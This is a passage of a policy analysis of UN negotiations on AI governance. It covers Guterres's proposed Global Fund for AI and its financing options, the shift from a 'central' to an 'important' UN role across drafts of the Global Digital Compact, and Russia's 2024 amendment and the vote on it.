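In July 2025, Guterres submitted his report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). It sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have little computing power, unreliable electricity and internet, and few experts. Those in tier 1 have begun to try out AI in areas such as health and farming. Those in tier 4 develop their own large models. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

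The report's central proposal is a Global Fund for AI with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, and some of them towards tier 2. Each would gain a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, and a national strategy.

This is 10 to 30 times the zero draft's target of $100 million, but it is still modest when divided among many countries. The UN classes 92 states as especially vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. Split equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, and $100 million would give each about $1 million.

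A steering committee would guide the fund, with members including donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, but the report leaves open how many seats each would have. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments. The fund would publish its decisions. It would also close once it had met its goals, which might reassure donors who fear another permanent institution.

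The report suggests several ways to raise money beyond ordinary donations:

- Large technology companies could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions.
- Donor governments could make long-term pledges, against which the fund would sell bonds to raise money immediately.
- Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invested an equivalent amount in AI capacity.

The first idea could raise a lot only if companies took part on a large scale. Raising $1 billion would require contributions on $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The report's model is the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But governments impose that charge on passengers, whereas a technology company could refuse to join the scheme or leave it at any time.

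The AI bonds follow the example of Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. Bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. They made money available sooner, but they depended on donor governments signing legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. AI bonds would need similar pledges, so governments would still need persuading to pay.

Guterres's report also gives some support to the Compact's critics, because it offers a reason to doubt paragraph 63's emphasis on private investment. It finds that countries in tiers 0 and 1 have great difficulty attracting private investors because the expected returns are too low for the risk. Public money, philanthropy and aid would have to come before private investment became realistic.

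The proposal is still needed despite other large funds. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa announced a $60 billion fund, for example, but the report warns that several such announcements do not identify a source for the money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still miss out.

Guterres also proposed two cheaper measures: a platform for funders to share information and avoid duplicate projects, and a service to match donated computing time and training with countries that need them. He invited governments to offer national centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building.

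### What happened to the proposal

The G77 welcomed the report in January 2026, but its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) did not mention the proposed fund by name. The statement repeated the group's broader demand for adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries".

A month earlier, the Assembly had negotiated its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on the internet and development. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), the G77 group of developing countries sought stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, but the EU and others wanted the text to stay consistent with the Compact, and they largely prevailed. Richer countries thus used the Compact, which was supposed to be a starting point for helping developing countries with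 AI, as a reason not to promise more.

The AI section of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* does not mention a Global Fund. In the document, states ask UN agencies to find and fill gaps in their AI training, including through a fellowship for government officials. They also invite the UN's telecommunications agency to set up a task force on financing digital development in general. The task force must work within existing resources and report in 2027.

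Guterres kept campaigning for the fund. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, UN News reported in *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). According to UN India, he said this was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund.

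The network of national centres had advanced further by then. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Nominating a centre was an easier commitment for governments, since a country can choose one it already runs and keep control of the budget.

In November 2026 Guterres attended a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. They also proposed shared regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI, to give every country access to a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports these appeals but no pledges to the Global Fund. Guterres leaves office at the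 end of December, as allAfrica (2026) noted, so his successor will probably have to raise the $3 billion.

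## Disputes over the UN's role and Russia's amendment

In 2024, the United States considered several new UN institutions for AI premature, including the Global Fund. American officials, unlike their Chinese counterparts, did not want the UN at the centre of AI governance. Russia objected instead to UN involvement in countries' domestic affairs and to the influence of non-governmental groups. Negotiators toned down the text's description of the UN's role, and governments rejected two drafts. On the day of the summit, Russia tried to change the Pact itself.

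### The American paper of spring 2024

In late April 2024, the news site Devex published *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), which reported on a confidential paper that the United States had given to other governments at the UN. The US paper responded to the Advisory Body, which had briefed member states on 25 March. The Advisory Body's proposals resembled those in its final report and included a global fund starting at $10 billion, a hundred times the target in the zero draft.

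US officials called any proposal for new panels, funds or processes "premature". They wanted governments to first work out what existing UN agencies could not do. They accepted that the UN had a unique role in building consensus on AI policy, but did not accept that it should be at the centre of international work on AI. They also warned other governments not to read the US-led General Assembly resolution of March as a call for new UN bodies.

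The United States proposed using existing UN agencies instead. The Food and Agriculture Organization could study how AI might improve food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could do the same for weather forecasts. Other agencies were already helping countries build AI skills. Much of the remaining work would stay outside the UN, with companies, scientists and civil society taking part.

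The officials also thought a proposed scientific panel might struggle to agree on technical questions, which could make it "counterproductive". They thought a proposed UN forum could duplicate existing ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy.

Diplomats told Lynch of a turf war between the UN's technology envoy, who wanted a central role for the UN, and agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, which argued that they already did what the envoy was proposing. This gives the American concern about duplication some support, although the agencies also had their own work to protect. But leaving AI to individual agencies would also leave a gap, because a food or weather agency can assess AI in its own field, while general-purpose models create risks in many fields at once.

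### From "central" to "important"

The table compares two passages on the UN's authority, from the United Nations zero draft to the adopted text.

| Text | The UN's role in AI governance | New UN office for digital technology |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "Central", in supporting it | Recommendation that the General Assembly establish one |
| Rev.1 | "Vital", in supporting and facilitating it | Request for a proposal |
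| Rev.2 | "Critical", in enabling and supporting it | Commitment to establish a "lean office" |
| Rev.3 | "Important", in shaping, enabling and supporting it | Request for a proposal |
| Adopted text | "Important" | Request for a proposal |

Calling the UN's role "central" presumably means that other organisations should plan their work around the UN, while "important" allows it to be one organisation among several. "Vital" and "critical" fall between the two, because they imply that the UN is necessary but not that it ranks above the others.

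The verbs, by contrast, became stronger. In the zero draft, the UN only supported AI governance, which could mean helping with rules that others had written. Rev.3 added "shaping", which implies influence over the rules themselves. This may have been a compromise that gave one side a weaker adjective and the other a stronger verb, but it is unclear who asked for either change.

Another change probably mattered more. In the zero draft, states would have used the Compact to "establish the foundations for international governance of AI", which implied that none existed yet. From Rev.1 onwards, they would instead "advance" this governance in ways that "complement" work elsewhere. The new wording took account of work already begun by the G7, the safety summits and others, and was close to the American view.

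Rev.3 also shifted authority from the Secretary-General to member states. In Rev.2, the June draft, states recognised his role in leading the UN system's work on digital technology, and the new co-facilitators only had to consult governments and others on the terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Rev.3 dropped the sentence on his leadership and required an "intergovernmental process" to settle the terms. It also placed both bodies "within the United Nations" instead of under its auspices. Governments were thus willing to have AI institutions inside the UN but wanted to control how they were set up.

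### The case for UN leadership and the charge of overreach

The Advisory Body based its case for the UN on membership. It told governments in March that no other institution was as inclusive or legitimate, or as able to bring the whole world together. This is a strong argument for the 118 countries that were party to none of the AI initiatives the Advisory Body had examined. In 2023 Guterres had suggested an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Advisory Body thought it was too early for one and did not ask for a global regulator.

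China also wanted the UN to lead. At the opening of the talks in early April, a Chinese diplomat called for the UN to be "the main channel for AI governance", in a process driven by member states that would respect national sovereignty. This would include every government but could leave less room for companies, researchers and civil society. The United States and its allies preferred a multistakeholder model, in which these groups help to make the rules, so they resisted a strong UN partly because they opposed more government control over technology.

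Fiona Alexander, the former US Commerce Department official who later circulated Rev.4, accused the UN of a "backroom" power grab in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Alexander complained that the Advisory Body had published its interim report only two months after being set up and had then ignored most of the feedback. The body's main proposals had appeared in the Compact while it was still debating its final report. Alexander also argued that the UN's specialised agencies were more open to outsiders than its headquarters, and that authoritarian governments had long hoped to use the UN to control the internet.

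Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told Lynch about an attempt to concentrate digital governance in the Secretary-General's office. But he praised the draft's frequent references to human rights, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that the draft mainly served authoritarian governments.

The complaint about timing is fair, but the charge of a power grab is weaker. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could make binding rules, and governments would write the terms for both. The charge fits the proposed office better, since that would have given the Secretariat permanent staff and a broad remit.

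### Who broke the silence, and why

According to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), more than ten states and groups, including the EU, the United States, Russia and the G77, objected to Rev.3. DENIC dates both the deadline and the objections to 17 July, a day after the deadline ICANN reported.

Western governments criticised the chapters on AI, data governance and follow-up because these would create new institutions and processes, and they wanted more support for the Internet Governance Forum. According to CEPA, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan also objected, partly because of the AI proposals.

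It is less clear what Russia and the G77 opposed in July. DNSRF complained that outsiders could not see where governments disagreed and had to infer it from the changes in Rev.4. Rev.3, the UN's July draft, would have committed states to refrain from internet shutdowns and to restrict access only where this was lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Rev.4 replaced these four tests with a weaker requirement that restrictions follow national legislation and comply with international law. It also revived the phrase "enhanced cooperation", which many internet specialists distrust because governments could use it to justify new intergovernmental bodies. Neither change would have been an obvious request from the EU or the United States.

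Western governments achieved less on AI. Rev.4 still included the panel, the dialogue and the proposal for a new UN office when Alexander summarised it on 28 August.

India, Eritrea, Iran and other G77 members joined Russia in objecting to Rev.4, mainly over human rights and internet shutdowns, even though the wording on shutdowns was already weaker than in July. DENIC does not list AI among the reasons, or any Western government among the objectors. This suggests that by late August AI was probably no longer the main obstacle to an agreement.

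### Russia's amendment and the vote of 22 September

In 2022 the General Assembly decided that governments should agree on the Pact by consensus before the summit. On the morning of the summit, Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the Assembly that they had not done so. The UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), the official record, records him saying that delegations had never met to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph, and that its coordinators had favoured Western countries. Russia wanted the talks to continue, and would propose an amendment if the Assembly went ahead anyway.

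The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024) lists six sponsors: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Vershinin named only Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia, which may be why accounts of the sponsors differ.

The amendment, numbered A/79/L.3, would have added one paragraph to the Pact itself and none to the Compact. In it, states would have:

- reaffirmed that decisions among governments must drive the UN;
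- reaffirmed that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a rule from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter;
- asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its programmes were obeying this rule, and whether their work overlapped, "in particular as a result of the adoption of this Pact";
- asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to avoid such overlap by the Assembly's 80th session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026.

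The text does not mention AI, digital technology or the Compact.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The UN press release *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* gives the country's full name, while the meeting record calls it Congo. The neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo voted for the motion but did not propose it.

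Under the Assembly's rules, two speakers could speak for such a motion and two against it before an immediate vote. Mexico and Cameroon supported it. Mexico's delegate said nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations, and that Mexico would also have liked to propose changes. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that negotiators had heard the substance of the amendment and ignored it. Belarus asked the Assembly to consider the text.

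The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The amendment's six sponsors and Sudan voted against it. China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. India voted for the motion, although it had broken the silence on Rev.4 less than a month earlier. The other 28 UN members, including Venezuela and Eritrea, do not appear in the roll call.

The Assembly voted on a motion not to consider Russia's amendment, and after the motion passed it never voted on the amendment itself. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service on UN talks, mistakenly describes the result as 143 countries voting against the amendment and seven in favour. A government could support the motion because it disliked Russia's text, but also because it wanted to stand with the African Group or feared that one change would lead to many others.

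On 7 October, Pakistan spoke for a group of sixteen like-minded countries that shared several of Russia's complaints, according to the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). The group regretted that governments had not negotiated line by line and that the Pact did not mention non-interference in internal affairs. Yet only four of its members (Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria) had voted against the motion. Seven had abstained, two were not in the roll call, and Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe had voted in favour. The 143 votes for the motion show that few countries were willing to reopen the deal for Russia, but not how many agreed with its proposed addition.

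After the vote, the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without voting again. Russia could have asked for a vote on the whole text but did not.

### What the amendment could have meant for AI

The amendment would have left every AI paragraph of the Compact in place. Any effect on AI governance would have been indirect and can only be inferred from the amendment's wording, since Vershinin did not mention AI when introducing it.

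The request for a review was probably the most important part of Russia's amendment. The Panel and the Dialogue would have been obvious candidates for review, because the Pact's adoption led to both and UN agencies such as ITU and UNESCO already worked on AI. Guterres's proposals on duplication would also have been due in the same session in which the Panel began its work and the Dialogue first met. Governments that disliked either body could have used the proposals to argue for merging it with another body or cutting its budget. Russia's text was close to the American paper on this point, although the United States voted for the motion to set Russia's text aside.

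The line on decisions among governments could have helped states that wanted to limit the role of companies and civil society in the Dialogue. The line on domestic jurisdiction might have discouraged the Panel from examining how a government uses AI at home, for example to monitor its citizens. But that rule already applies to the UN through the Charter, so repeating it would mainly have strengthened an existing argument.

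### Russia's dissociation and other reservations

Vershinin had warned that Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus if the amendment failed, which meant letting the text pass while recording that it did not agree with all of it. He did so for both the Pact and the Compact in *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*. His main objections to the Compact were that it helped non-governmental groups gain equal standing with governments in decisions on technology, and that it created review mechanisms with unclear mandates. He did not mention AI here either, and he welcomed the parts on access to technology and the digital divide.

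The Compact is not binding, so the dissociation did not release Russia from any legal duty. It was more useful for later negotiations, because UN diplomats often reuse wording that states have already agreed on. Vershinin insisted that the disputed passages could not be copied into other UN documents without new agreement among all members.

China abstained on the motion, and its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact a day later, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The foundation takes this as a sign of a substantial difference between China and Russia, which often act together.

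Other governments had joined the consensus but still disagreed about what it meant for AI. In the General Assembly's October debate, China called for the UN to keep its "leading role" in AI governance, although the Compact describes that role only as important. The US representative, Chris Lu, said that nothing in the Compact required a new UN office on AI and that the United States did not support one. Switzerland wanted the Panel and the Dialogue to build on existing UN work. The EU wanted the setup of both bodies to include human rights and the participation of non-governmental groups, which was nearly the opposite of Russia's position.

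### How the United States and Russia changed sides

In August 2025 the United States, under President Trump, let the Assembly adopt the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. A month later it rejected central international governance of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and Russia voted in favour. The remaining 74 UN members abstained or did not vote.

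The American position had hardened by 2026. Officials under President Biden had also opposed a central role for the UN and doubted that a scientific panel would work. But they had called new bodies premature, which left room to accept them later, and they had joined the consensus on the Compact. In 2026 the United States voted against the scientific panel's members, six months after it had allowed the panel's terms to pass.

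Russia's vote is easier to reconcile with its 2024 statements. Vershinin had wanted the UN to have a "central coordinating role" in world affairs, and had argued that new mandates could come only from proper negotiations among governments. Governments had since negotiated the Panel's terms in this way. Supporting the Panel also carried little risk for Russia, because the Panel cannot tell any government what to do.
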